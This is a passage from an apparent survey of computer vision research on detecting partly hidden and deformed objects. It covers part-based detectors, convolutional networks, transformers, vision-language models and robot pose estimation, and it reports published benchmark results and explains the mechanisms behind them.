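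They then added 16 components for partly hidden cars to the DPM's 6 for visible ones, making 22. For example, a component for cars with a hidden left end has its parts on the right end and learns the appearance of the other car that is usually on the left. The table compares average precision at each level of occlusion. These scores are not normalised, so they are best compared across each row.

| Share of the car hidden | DPM | DPM with occlusion patterns |
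|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 20–40% | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 40–60% | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 60–80% | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 80–100% | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| All cars | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The patterns raised the score for cars that were 60% to 80% hidden from 0.05 to 0.26, but they raised the overall score by less than 0.02, as Hoiem and colleagues had warned. That small gain still meant about 1,000 more cars found. The patterns also made the detector worse on cars that were less than 40% hidden, perhaps because each new component adds another way to mistake a clearly visible car for a partly hidden one, or to draw its box in the wrong place. A designer therefore has to decide how many easy detections to give up for each difficult one gained.

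The results probably understate the benefit, because KITTI's annotators missed some partly hidden cars. Roughly the first 70 "false alarms" of the new detector were real cars without a label. For pedestrians, the gain was small even at 60–80% occlusion, from 0.050 to 0.057. People appear in many poses and behind many different things, so their occlusion patterns are presumably less regular.

Pepik and colleagues also tried detecting the two cars as a pair, expecting the front car, which is easier to see, to help locate the one behind. This did worse than the ordinary DPM on the full data set. In long rows of parked cars, the front car of one pair is often the rear car of another, which made the conflicting pairs hard to combine.

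### Labelling each cell as visible or hidden

A fixed set of occlusion patterns cannot cover every case on a kitchen worktop, where a cereal box or a hand can hide any part of a saucepan. Another approach is to decide for each HOG cell whether it shows the object. *Occlusion-Aware Object Localization, Segmentation and Pose Estimation* (Brahmbhatt, Ben Amor and Christensen, 2015) builds on a 2011 method by Gao, Packer and Koller that does this. The program learns one template for the object and another for whatever covers it. It labels each cell in the window as visible or hidden, and scores visible cells with the object template and hidden cells with the other.

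Without a penalty for labelling cells hidden, the program could treat any mismatch as occlusion. It therefore applies a learned penalty for each hidden cell, and another for each pair of neighbouring cells with different labels, since occluders usually cover a connected area. Brahmbhatt and colleagues' program also divides the picture into regions of similar appearance and adds a penalty when cells in the same region have different labels. If most of a cereal box is labelled hidden, the rest of the box tends to be labelled hidden too. The program finds the best labelling for each position without trying every combination, using a standard method that splits a network into two pieces by cutting the links with the smallest total weight.

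The method was tested on eight kitchen objects, including a colander, a thermos and a pair of scissors. It mislabelled 13.5% of the object area on average, an error 42% lower than the 2011 method's. At one false alarm per image, both methods found a similar share of the objects, but the new one did better over the whole range of lower false-alarm rates.

The labels also help to estimate an object's position and orientation. A standard method fits the edges of a 3-D model to the edges in the image, and an occluder adds edges that cause errors in the fit. Ignoring the edges in cells labelled as hidden reduced the average error from 8.2 cm to 2.2 cm along the axis that normally points away from the camera, and reduced the error in one of the three rotation angles from 7.9 to 2.3 degrees. An error of 8 cm is enough for a gripper to miss a cup. The labelling method needs training pictures with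 each object's visible pixels marked. The comparison with the 2011 method showed each object from a single viewpoint.

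## Deformable bodies: detecting cats and people in unusual shapes

A curled-up cat can be in full view and still not match a model of a cat, so working out which cells are hidden does not help. The DPM has movable parts to cope with changes of shape, and its scores for individual PASCAL categories show how much change those parts could handle.

The table gives the average precision that Hoiem and colleagues reported on the 2007 test set for the DPM and for Vedaldi and colleagues' detector, which relies more on texture.

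| Category | DPM | Texture-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Bicycle | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Person | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Cow | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Cat | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Dog | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Bird | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The test set contains 348 horses and 358 cats, so a difference in numbers cannot explain why the DPM scored nearly four times as high on horses. A more likely reason is that a cat's whole body bends, whereas a horse's trunk keeps its shape when its legs and neck move. People bend too, but the head and shoulders of an upright person keep roughly the same outline.

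But the categories differ in more than deformation. The texture-based detector also beat the DPM on cows, which seldom curl up. Of the DPM's confident false alarms for cows, 71% were objects from similar categories, such as horses and sheep.

### Heads without bodies

The DPM did better on cats that ran off the edge of the picture than on whole ones, with a normalised precision of 0.27 against 0.16. The texture-based detector scored almost the same on both (0.38 and 0.37). The DPM scored 0.31 on cats whose legs were not visible and 0.15 on cats whose legs were visible. It scored only 0.05 when the face was not visible.

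The DPM was detecting heads but missing bodies. As with the dog behind the sofa, a box around the head usually counts as correct only when the body is out of view. The DPM's six most confident false alarms for cats were all on real cats. Five had boxes that fitted badly and one was a duplicate, and each scored higher than at least 96% of the correct detections.

### Why a spring cannot describe a curled cat

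Suppose a cat model has a tail part anchored 12 cells behind the head, where a standing cat's tail would be. When the cat curls up, its tail lies beside its nose, 12 cells from the anchor. At the initial weight of 0.1, the penalty for this shift is 0.1 × 12² = 14.4. Even at 0.01, the lowest weight allowed in training, the penalty is 1.44, more than any part contributed in the pedestrian example.

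Training can move the minimum of a quadratic penalty, but there is only one. If it lies halfway between the two poses, each pose has a penalty of 0.01 × 6² = 0.36, which is tolerable. But the penalty is then lowest for a tail in the middle of the cat's flank, where there almost never is one. With a spring this loose, the tail template can also match any tail-like edge within six cells, such as the fringe of a rug.

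Curling up also moves all the parts together, but the DPM penalises each part's displacement separately. If each of eight parts could be in either its standing or its curled position, the model would allow 2⁸ = 256 arrangements, most of which no cat can adopt. Parts can shift but cannot rotate or bend, so a template for a straight tail fits a curved one badly wherever it is placed.

Texture changes little when a body bends, because each patch of fur is small compared with the bend. Suppose 120 of the 200 visible patches on a standing cat show stripes. If curling up hides 50 patches, 30 of them striped, then 90 of the remaining 150 show stripes. Stripes appear on 60% of the visible patches in both poses, so a bag of visual words hardly changes.

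The texture-based detector also proposed boxes more flexibly, which probably accounts for some of its advantage on cats. It needed enough pixels to show the fur. On cats of medium size for the category, it scored 0.45 against the DPM's 0.21, but on small ones the two scored about the same, at 0.15 and 0.16 respectively.

### Finding the head, then the body

In *The truth about cats and dogs*, Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues (2011) built on the DPM's success with heads. Their program first finds the head with a template, then learns the animal's colour and texture from that region and uses them to separate the rest of the animal from the background. The body can be in any pose because no template has to match it.

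This method did much better than whole-body templates on cats and dogs, and was about as accurate as the best PASCAL entries, including those that used bags of words.

A program that uses a cat's head to find its body assumes that the two look alike. This is roughly true of a ginger cat but less so of a Siamese, which has a dark face and a pale body. A grey cat on a grey rug is also hard to separate from its background, and the program has nothing to start from when the head is hidden.

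### Movable parts or more templates?

The DPM handles varied shapes by moving its parts and by using separate components for different kinds of view. Divvala, Efros and Hebert tested how much each contributes in *How Important Are “Deformable Parts” in the Deformable Parts Model?* (2012). The standard model had six components, one for each of three groups of box proportions and one for each group's mirror image. They replaced these with 15 components, each based on a group of training pictures that looked alike. For cats, the new groups corresponded to different poses, which box proportions often fail to distinguish.

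Mean average precision over the 20 PASCAL categories rose from 0.32 to 0.35. When the researchers instead gave each group one coarse and one fine template, both rigid, the score fell to 0.31, almost the same as the standard DPM's. This rigid version did about as well as the standard DPM on 11 categories, worse on six and better on three.

Movable parts therefore still added about 0.04 with 15 groups, but more templates could provide most of the gain that movable parts gave the standard model. People were among the categories detected less accurately when parts could not move, probably because arms and legs can be arranged in too many ways for 15 rigid templates to cover.

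Adding templates has limits too. In tests on four categories with up to 100 groups, the gains levelled off at around 15. One likely reason is that each group needs enough examples. Splitting 300 training pictures into 15 groups gives an average of 20 per group, but splitting them into 100 leaves only three. The grouping method also mattered. When the groups were based on box proportions, the detector did slightly worse with 15 groups than with six.

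### Deformation, texture and clutter across 1,000 categories

Twenty categories are too few to separate the effect of deformation from the other differences between a cat and a bicycle. In *Detecting avocados to zucchinis*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues compared the two leading systems from the 2012 ImageNet challenge, which had 1,000 categories. One was a neural network called SuperVision, and the other was an Oxford system that combined SIFT features with the DPM. Each system could make five guesses per picture, and succeeded if at least one guess had the right category and a box that overlapped the object by at least half.

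People had labelled each category as deformable, like a water snake, or rigid, like a mug. The Oxford system succeeded on 51% of pictures in deformable categories and 49% in rigid ones, while SuperVision succeeded on 74% and 57%. Most of SuperVision's gap came from other properties of the categories, since nearly all the natural ones are deformable and natural objects were easier for both systems. Among man-made objects alone, SuperVision succeeded on 60% of pictures in deformable categories and 57% in rigid ones.

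These results do not contradict the cat scores, because the "deformable" label describes the category, not the pose in a particular picture. A water snake counts as deformable even when it lies straight. ImageNet's pictures are also easier than PASCAL's. A box copied from another picture of the same category would be right about 21% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 9% on PASCAL.

Texture affected localisation more for SuperVision, a neural network, than for the Oxford system. When SuperVision identified the category correctly, it also located the object 82% of the time for highly textured categories, such as honeycomb, but 65% of the time for untextured ones. The Oxford system's figure stayed between 65% and 68% at every level of texture.

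Russakovsky and colleagues measured clutter by running a program that proposes boxes likely to contain an object of any kind, and counting how many it proposed before one fitted the target. A typical ImageNet category needed about 12 boxes and a typical PASCAL category about 60, while ping-pong balls needed 758. Accuracy tended to be lower for categories that needed more boxes, with a correlation of −0.45 for the Oxford system and −0.70 for SuperVision.

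This is consistent with the finding by Hoiem and colleagues that background caused few of the DPM's confident errors, because they counted false alarms, whereas the ImageNet measure shows how hard the target is to pick out. That measure also reflects size, since a ping-pong ball is easy to overlook even in a tidy room.

### People in Cubist paintings

Cubist painters broke figures into pieces and rearranged them, for example by showing a face from the front and the side at once. Viewers can usually still find the person. In *Detecting People in Cubist Art*, Ginosar, Haas and colleagues tested whether detectors can too, using 218 Picasso paintings whose titles indicate that they depict people.

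Eighteen participants drew boxes around the figures, and the researchers combined the boxes into a reference set. When scoring a participant, they left that person's own boxes out of the reference. They then ran four detectors trained only on photographs: Dalal and Triggs's HOG detector, the DPM, Poselets (which learns its parts from people's annotations of the body) and R-CNN (an early neural-network detector). The F-measure in the table combines precision and recall into one number, which is low if either is low.

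| | Precision | Recall | F-measure | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.83 | – |
| DPM | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Poselets | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| R-CNN | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| HOG | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The participants also rated how lifelike the figures were on a five-point scale. Their F-measure fell gradually as the figures became less lifelike, and the scores of the DPM and Poselets fell similarly, though from a much lower level. The HOG detector's score collapsed as soon as the figures were less than fully lifelike. Ginosar and colleagues take the similar decline in people, the DPM and Poselets as support for the theory that the brain represents objects by their parts. This is fairly weak evidence, because any method that relies on recognisable parts will do worse as the parts become harder to recognise, whether or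 not it works like a brain.

The DPM's 0.38 is surprisingly close to the 0.41 it scored on ordinary PASCAL photographs, given how badly it did on cats. This does not show that springs can absorb large rearrangements, because the paintings were easier in two ways. Every painting contained a person, and in a portrait the figure fills so much of the canvas that even a rough box counts as correct. Most of the figures were also portraits or full frontal views, so the parts probably did not have to move far. In one painting with a split face, the DPM matched only one of the two views and drew its box off to one side.

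### Unusual poses and camouflage today

R-CNN's successors find people in unusual poses much more reliably, but some still rely heavily on the pose being familiar. In *Fast and Accurate Body Estimation in Pixels, World Space and Scenes*, Cao (2026) compared YOLO11m, a fast general-purpose detector, with Meta's SAM 3 (*SAM 3*, 2025), which finds and outlines anything that matches a short phrase. On a set of extreme yoga poses, YOLO11m found 95.2% of the people and SAM 3 found all of them.

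Upside-down pictures were harder. SAM 3's average precision for people, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 65.6 to 51.6, while YOLO11m's fell from about 62 to 27.1. Cao then retrained YOLO11m on data with rotated pictures and other additions. Its score on upside-down pictures rose to 56.2, but its score on upright ones fell by 2.8 points. Most of the weakness therefore seems to come from the training pictures, not the network's design.

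Unusual poses are rare in training data partly because automatic filters remove them. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, studied people kneeling or bending on building sites, whom robots must avoid. Their pipeline discarded pictures in which it could not confidently locate the person's joints. Kneeling and bending people made up about 2% of what remained, and four separate checks suggested that the filter rejected them more often than people in other poses.

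Agarwal and colleagues also rendered the same 200 scenes with people standing and then in poses from their collection, keeping the camera and lighting fixed. A small YOLO model, fine-tuned on construction pictures, detected 54.6% of the standing people, but its detection rate was about 17 percentage points lower for the posed ones. Bent people take up less height in the picture, but matching the heights in a subset of 130 people with little overlap still left a gap of 18 to 25 points. The absolute figures may not apply to real sites, since the people were computer-generated and the fine-tuning used only 200 pictures.

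Texture, which helped with bent cats, is little use for an animal whose coat matches the ground. Models for finding camouflaged animals outline them, and researchers score each outline from 0 to 1 with the structure measure, which compares the outline's overall shape with the animal's true shape. *Modality-Agnostic Prompt Learning for Multi-Modal Camouflaged Object Detection* (2026) lists scores on COD10K, a standard set of such pictures, of 0.771 for a model from 2020 and 0.896 for one of the best from 2025.

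Video is harder. SAM 2, the predecessor of SAM 3, scores 90.7% on an older test of following objects through a video. According to *MOSEv2* (2025), it scores 50.9% on a newer test that adds difficulties such as camouflage, crowds and bad weather.

The camouflage scores also come from tests in which every picture contains a hidden animal. In *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested three existing models on pictures without one. Two of them reported a camouflaged object in about 95% of empty scenes and in every picture of an ordinary, clearly visible object. Mundy's aircraft detector made similar false detections when he loosened its threshold. Chen and colleagues trained their own model on pictures with and without camouflaged objects. It reached a structure measure of 0.874 but still raised false alarms on 5% of the empty scenes and 18% of the pictures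 of ordinary objects.

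## Neural networks and vision-language models shown partly hidden objects

By 2015, convolutional neural networks had almost doubled the detection scores of earlier methods for many kinds of object. Pepik, Benenson and colleagues (2015) examined the remaining errors in *What is Holding Back Convnets for Detection?* They tested three networks inside R-CNN, which proposes boxes that may contain an object and uses a network to classify the contents of each. The test pictures came from PASCAL3D+, a version of the PASCAL data with 3-D labels. Mean average precision ranged from 0.51 to 0.59, and one network beat the other two at every size, viewpoint and level of occlusion. But all three did badly on objects that were partly hidden, ran off the picture or were less than 120 pixels tall.

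Learned features removed some classical weaknesses. HOG captures a cat's outline but loses most of the fur texture, while a bag of visual words captures the texture without the outline. A neural network can use both, because it learns from labelled pictures which patterns distinguish the categories. It can also recognise a curled-up cat without the springs of a deformable part model, provided that enough cats in the training pictures are curled up. Occlusion is harder to learn from examples, because almost anything can cover any part of an object.

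### How a convolutional network adds up evidence

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called **filters**, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the products. Filters in the first layer respond to edges and colours. The next layer slides its own filters over those responses, and after several layers some filters respond to a wheel or a patch of fur. Between groups of layers, a step called **pooling** typically keeps only the strongest response in each block of 2 by 2 positions, so a wheel can move slightly without changing the result much. VGG-16, a widely used network from 2014, pools five times and turns a picture 224 pixels wide into a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 512 numbers at each.

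The final layers turn those 49 positions into a score for each category. Some networks learn a separate weight for every number in the grid, much as the HOG detector does, and others average the grid first. In both designs, positions that show an occluder also affect the scores.

Suppose a network has to choose between "car" and "bus", and a car fills 40 positions, each of which adds 2 to the score for "car" and nothing to "bus". If a blank board covers 30 of them and activates no filters, the network still chooses "car", by 20 to 0. If a sofa covers them instead, and its flat panels look enough like the side of a bus that each covered position adds 1 to "bus", the network chooses "bus" by 30 to 20.

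Training a network only on unobstructed vehicles does not teach it to ignore a sofa in front of one. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) describe the same mechanism in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*. Neurons that respond to fur will fire when a cat is in front of the vehicle, whereas a plain mask activates fewer misleading neurons.

### Vehicles at three levels of occlusion

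Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much occlusion reduced classification accuracy on vehicles from PASCAL3D+. In their test set, Occluded-Vehicles, white boxes, random noise, textured boxes or cut-out photographs of other objects cover 20–40%, 40–60% or 60–80% of each vehicle. Researchers still use OccludedPASCAL3D+, a closely related set with the same three levels. The table gives the share of vehicles each model classified correctly when cut-out objects partly covered them. All the models were trained only on unobstructed vehicles.

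| Share of vehicle hidden | 0% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.2% | 93.8% | 79.6% | 62.2% |
| Earlier compositional model | 92.1% | 92.3% | 90.6% | 87.1% |
| Compositional network | 99.3% | 97.9% | 94.6% | 88.4% |

At 40–60% occlusion, VGG-16 scored 92.0% when white boxes covered the objects and 79.6% when cut-out objects did, so most of the loss with cut-out objects came from what they added to the image. At 60–80% occlusion, it scored between 59.5% and 67.9% whatever the occluder was.

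The compositional network uses VGG-16 to describe each position in a picture but replaces the final layers. It sorts the descriptions from the training pictures into groups of similar ones, which often correspond to parts such as tyres. For each category, it learns how likely each group is at each position, with four versions to cover different viewpoints. Tyres, for example, are likely along the bottom of a car. It also learns five occluder models from random pictures without vehicles, which record how common each group is regardless of position.

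To score a category, the network compares two explanations at every position and keeps the better one:

score = sum over all positions of max(object score, occluder score)

In the sofa example, suppose the car model scores 5 at each of the 10 visible positions and 0 at each of the 30 covered ones, while the bus model scores 1 at each visible position and 3 at each covered one. Without an occluder model, "bus" wins by 100 to 50. Adding an occluder model that scores 1 at each visible position and 2.5 at each covered one raises the car's total to 10 × 5 + 30 × 2.5 = 125. The bus's total stays at 100 because the bus model already scores higher than the occluder model on the sofa. The network therefore chooses "car", by 125 to 100.

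The occluder models set a minimum score at each position, so a sofa in front of the car can lower the car's score by only a limited amount. Black and Jepson's error measure similarly limited the effect of each bad pixel. Unlike the occluder template in Girshick and colleagues' person model, the occluder models can apply anywhere on the object.

The network is also less accurate when each position summarises too large an area. A version that used VGG-16's grid after the fourth pooling step classified 88.1% of the most heavily covered vehicles correctly, but one that used the coarser grid after the fifth step classified only 72.8% correctly. Cut-out objects have ragged edges, and a coarse grid has more positions that mix the occluder with the vehicle. The network in the table combines the two grids.

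### Real occluders and a human comparison

Pasted occluders may leave clues that real ones don't, so Kortylewski and colleagues also tested vehicles that were partly hidden in ordinary photographs. They trained the models either on unobstructed vehicles alone or with artificial occlusion added to the training pictures. They used two methods of adding it: CutOut blanks out random squares 70 pixels wide, and CutPaste covers the vehicles with the same four kinds of occluder as in the test above. The table shows the results for vehicles that were 60–80% hidden.

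| Training pictures | VGG-16 | Compositional network |
|---|---|---|
| Unobstructed vehicles | 63.0% | 86.3% |
| With squares blanked out | 75.3% | 86.3% |
| With occluders pasted on | 80.8% | 90.4% |

The compositional network scores highest in every row, but this group contains only 73 pictures. Trained without pasted occluders, it recognised four more of them than VGG-16 trained with pasted occluders (86.3% against 80.8%). At 40–60% occlusion, the gap between the same two models is three pictures out of 306. An ordinary network can therefore learn to cope with much of the occlusion if it sees enough of it in training. The clearest advantage of modelling occluders is that the network doesn't need to see any during training.

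Zhu and colleagues tested neural networks and people on 500 pictures of five types of vehicle, each partly covered by two to four unrelated objects. In 77% of the pictures, 60–80% of the vehicle was hidden. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 94.7% on the unobstructed originals to 62.6% on the covered versions, while people scored 93.3%.

The human figure is probably too high. The 25 participants typed a name for each object without knowing that there were only five possible answers, and the researchers dropped 5,359 of the 25,000 responses because they didn't match exactly one type of vehicle. Counting all of those as errors would lower the human score to about 73%. That would be too harsh, because participants would probably have got some of them right by choosing from a list, as the networks did. People also had unlimited time. They still scored between 10 and 31 points higher than VGG-16, depending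 on how the dropped responses are counted.

### The same benchmark in 2026

VGG-16 is now a historical baseline. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* includes OccludedPASCAL3D+ results for newer models, but the task is to estimate which way an object faces, to within 30 degrees, so the percentages can't be compared directly with those for naming vehicles.

| Share of object hidden | 0% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
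|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orient Anything V1, computer-generated training pictures | 71.0% | 66.9% | 61.3% | 48.0% |
| Orient Anything V1, with real photographs added | 78.4% | 78.0% | 75.9% | 64.5% |
| Orient Anything V2 | 76.5% | 75.0% | 74.0% | 70.6% |
| Shared-frame model (2026) | 79.8% | 79.5% | 75.4% | 63.0% |

Three of the four models lose less than five points when about half of the object is hidden. Under heavier occlusion, the shared-frame model loses 17 points, but Orient Anything V2 loses only 6. V2 works on pictures with about four times as many pixels, which may help when little of the object is visible. Its training data also includes ImageNet3D, which overlaps with the test data, so part of its lead may come from training on similar or identical pictures.

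The shared-frame model's training videos contained little natural occlusion, so its developers covered parts of the frames at random. They also attribute the model's robustness to occlusion to RANSAC, the random sampling method that Lowe had ruled out for finding objects in clutter. The model matches each pixel to a point on a simple 3-D shape, and RANSAC discards many matches that fall on the occluder. RANSAC works well here because most matches are correct up to moderate occlusion.

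### How a transformer weighs patches

The shared-frame model describes its pictures with a **vision transformer**, a design that has replaced convolutional networks in many systems. A typical transformer cuts a 224-pixel picture into 14 by 14 = 196 square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. In every layer, each patch then gathers information from all the others, a step called **attention**. For each pair of patches, the network calculates a relevance score *s*. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

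weight of patch *i* = exp(*sᵢ*) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

Suppose a transformer is processing a patch on a car door, and it gives the wheel and the window a score of 3 each and a blank board in front of the car a score of 0. The attention weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, so the board adds little to the door's description. A convolutional filter can't reduce the board's weight in this way, because it multiplies its inputs by the same weights whatever they show. But if the object in front is a sofa that also scores 3, all three patches have a weight of one third, and the sofa contributes as much to the door's description as the wheel or the window. The transformer has to learn to give occluders low scores, and clean training pictures contain few examples of them.

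*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) tested image classifiers on pictures with half of their patches, chosen at random, blacked out. A transformer with 22 million parameters still classified 70% of the pictures correctly. ResNet50, a convolutional network of similar size, scored 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

The black squares probably contributed to the collapse by adding hundreds of sharp edges as well as by hiding parts of the image. Such edges do not occur in ordinary photographs, and ResNet50's filters respond to edges. VGG-16 did much better when white boxes covered 60–80% of a vehicle, although it had far fewer categories to choose from.

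Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, seem to inherit some of this robustness. Most of them encode the picture with a transformer trained by CLIP, a method that teaches a model to match pictures with captions. *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) found that vision-language models also performed relatively well when patches of the picture were blanked out.

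### Can training cure the weakness?

Pepik and colleagues made extra training examples of truncated objects from complete ones. This raised average precision by 0.015 for slightly truncated objects but did not help with more heavily truncated ones. Training a separate network for each level of occlusion helped only when occlusion was low. They concluded that the design of the networks had to change.

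Later results suggest that this was too pessimistic. Training on images with pasted occluders raised VGG-16's score on heavily hidden vehicles by 18 points, with no change to its design. Most of Zhou and Yuan's improvement in pedestrian detection also came from training on partly hidden people. However, heavy occlusion still hurt performance in both cases, and naming a vehicle in a cropped picture is easier than finding one in a whole scene.

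The simplest way to train a network on partly hidden objects is to mask patches of the training pictures. If CutOut blanks out the badge on some cars and the wheels on others, the network can't rely on either. Instead of leaving the gaps blank, *MixPro* (2023) used a mask to combine pairs of training pictures, which made a transformer more accurate at every level of patch removal.

However, training with blank patches teaches a network to manage with less evidence, not to reject misleading evidence. Zhu and colleagues tested this with an earlier method that stores a network's responses to whole objects and uses them to fill in its responses to partly hidden ones. When plain masks covered more than 70% of the object, this memory raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8%. When real objects covered the vehicles, the network with the memory scored 46.0%, while the same type of network without it scored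 50.0%.

### Rain, snow and foliage

The shape of an occluder can matter as much as its size. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, covered pictures of 18 types of military vehicle with grey patterns, from 0% to 100% cover in steps of 5%. The solid patterns were a board sliding across the picture, six vertical bars, and randomly chosen squares of a grid. The scattered patterns imitated rain and snow. The table gives each model's average accuracy over all levels of cover, as a share of its accuracy on uncovered pictures.

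| | Convolutional CLIP | Transformer CLIP | Newer, larger transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clear pictures | 34.8% | 34.8% | 81.0% |
| Sliding board | 72.2% | 74.8% | 78.8% |
| Six bars | 50.0% | 54.5% | 81.1% |
| Grid squares | 48.9% | 64.5% | 76.7% |
| Rain | 32.6% | 54.7% | 62.2% |
| Snow | 38.2% | 60.0% | 60.4% |

Solid occluders reduced accuracy less than scattered ones. With about 80% of the picture covered, the newer transformer's accuracy fell by 22 points when the occluders were bars and by 60 points when they were rain.

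Patch size is a likely explanation. The newer model divides the picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A board over half of the picture leaves about half of the patches untouched. Snow over 10% of the picture covers about 20 pixels in the average patch, and because each flake is only one to three pixels wide, very few patches stay clear. Attention can give a low weight to an obscured patch, but this helps little when nearly every patch is partly obscured. Heat maps of the pixels that influenced one transformer are consistent with this explanation. When a board hid part of the vehicle, the influential pixels stayed on the visible part, but with 20% rain they had already begun to spread to the background.

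van Woerden and colleagues also adapted a CLIP model to the 18 vehicles by training a new final layer on 16 pictures of each. Accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6% to 88.0%, but the relative score in snow fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. The researchers describe this as a loss of robustness. Multiplying each relative score by the accuracy on clear pictures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before the training and 32% after it. The adapted model was therefore no worse in snow, but almost none of its 32-point improvement carried over.

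Foliage also breaks an object into small visible fragments. In *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video*, Pflugfelder, Lindenbaum and Cremers (2026) placed random grey triangles in front of a cartoon ape and asked a CLIP model to choose among 24 labels. The model failed once the triangles covered more than about 30% of the picture. When they covered about 90%, it was right 2% of the time, no better than guessing.

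The researchers then used motion to recover the hidden parts, since different fragments of the ape come into view as it moves behind the triangles. Their program tries different speeds and directions, shifts the frames to cancel each motion, and averages them. The correct motion lines up the ape and makes it stand out, while a wrong one blurs everything, so the program looks for the average with the highest contrast. At about 90% cover, the sequences had 26 frames on average, and 84% of the ape became visible at some point. CLIP identified 70% of the averaged pictures correctly.

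All of those sequences showed the same cartoon moving at a constant speed. The method also worked on a real video of a person walking behind foliage in a park. It chose the wrong motion for a car behind a garden fence, probably because the evenly spaced slats line up again at several different shifts.

### Vision-language models and hidden objects

Besides naming an object, a machine may need to recognise that it is partly hidden and know roughly what the hidden part looks like. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Visible*, tested this with O-Bench, a set of 4,588 multiple-choice questions about 1,365 pictures. They pasted computer-generated objects into the foreground of photographs of fully visible objects, so they knew exactly what was hidden. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 22 models tested, with three volunteers who answered 500 questions each.

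| Question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one named object partly hide another? | 84.5% | 97.0% | 50% |
| Is this object partly hidden? | 76.7% | 96.7% | 50% |
| Which description fits the complete object? | 66.3% | 91.3% | 25% |
| Questions that depend on the hidden part, such as how many tyres a truck has | 51.1% | 84.0% | 25% |
| What share of the object is hidden? | 32.5% | 79.0% | 25% |
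| Average | 62.2% | 89.6% | 35% |

Most of the models with publicly available weights recognised fewer than half of the partly hidden objects as hidden, and when they misjudged how much was hidden, they usually guessed too low. The 22 models' average score for choosing the right description of the complete object fell from 57% when less than a fifth of the object was hidden to 37% when at least two fifths was.

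Larger models did better only up to a point. InternVL3's average rose from 46.0% with 14 billion parameters to 51.2% with 38 billion, then was 51.0% with 78 billion. The 38-billion version also had an image encoder 20 times as large, so the improvement may have come from the encoder. Liu and colleagues suspect that the image encoder limits the largest models.

Letting a model reason at length before answering added about five points for each of the three models tested, but a model can reason only about what its image encoder has picked up. The difference between models was larger, as Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning (54.5%) still beat Claude 4 Opus with it (51.2%).

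The models tested in O-Bench date from 2025, and current ones are much stronger. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, 58% of which include a picture. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of the questions correctly.

The remaining errors are mostly visual, with mistakes in seeing causing 73% of all wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Partly hidden, overlapping or drawn-over objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, played a role in 16% of wrong answers. These shares are approximate because another AI model sorted the errors, though a second model found nearly the same ones. The exam includes only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so it does not measure how often models misread ordinary photographs.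 *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses in current models.

Extra reasoning still helps models little on visual questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote four similar versions of each question and measured how often a model would answer all four correctly on four tries each. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones.

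Asking again doesn't help much either, because when GPT-6.2 Astra gets a question wrong, it nearly always gets it wrong every time. Across all the questions, its chance of being right at least once in four tries was 97.9%, against 97.8% for a single try.

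## Robot picking from cluttered bins and shelves

A picking robot must identify an object correctly, or the customer gets the wrong product. To pick the object up, it also needs the object's **6D pose**, which is three numbers for position and three for rotation. If the position is a few centimetres off, the robot's fingers miss the object or knock over the item next to it. If the rotation is wrong, they may crush a packet of biscuits end to end.

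### Matching templates of the whole object

In 2011, Stefan Hinterstoisser and colleagues published LINEMOD, a method for detecting objects with little texture, such as plastic toys, on which SIFT finds few keypoints. It uses a depth camera, which records distance as well as colour at each pixel.

In the 2012 version, the program renders a 3-D model of the object from many directions. It turns each view into a template that lists the direction of the edge at points along the outline and the direction the surface faces at points inside it. The program slides every template across the picture and counts how many points match to within a few pixels. The best-matching template gives a rough pose, which the program then refines using the depth measurements.

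Each object needs many templates. *Back to the Feature* (2026), which also starts from rendered views, uses 1,944 templates per object, from 162 viewing directions with 12 rotations each.

Suppose a template has 100 points and the program accepts a match at 80. If a cereal box covers 40 of them, and 10 of those happen to match the edges of the box, the score is 70 and the program misses the object. Lowering the threshold to 65 would recover it but would also produce more false matches, as with Mundy's aircraft detector.

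The original LINEMOD pictures contain plenty of clutter but almost no occlusion. The developers reported about 97% correct poses on them in 2012. A pose usually counts as correct if the points of the 3-D model are, on average, within 10% of the object's diameter of their true positions, which is 2 cm for an object 20 cm across. *Latent-Class Hough Forests for 6 DoF Object Pose Estimation* (2016) suggested that the data set could be considered obsolete, because several methods handled clutter easily when nothing stood in front of the object.

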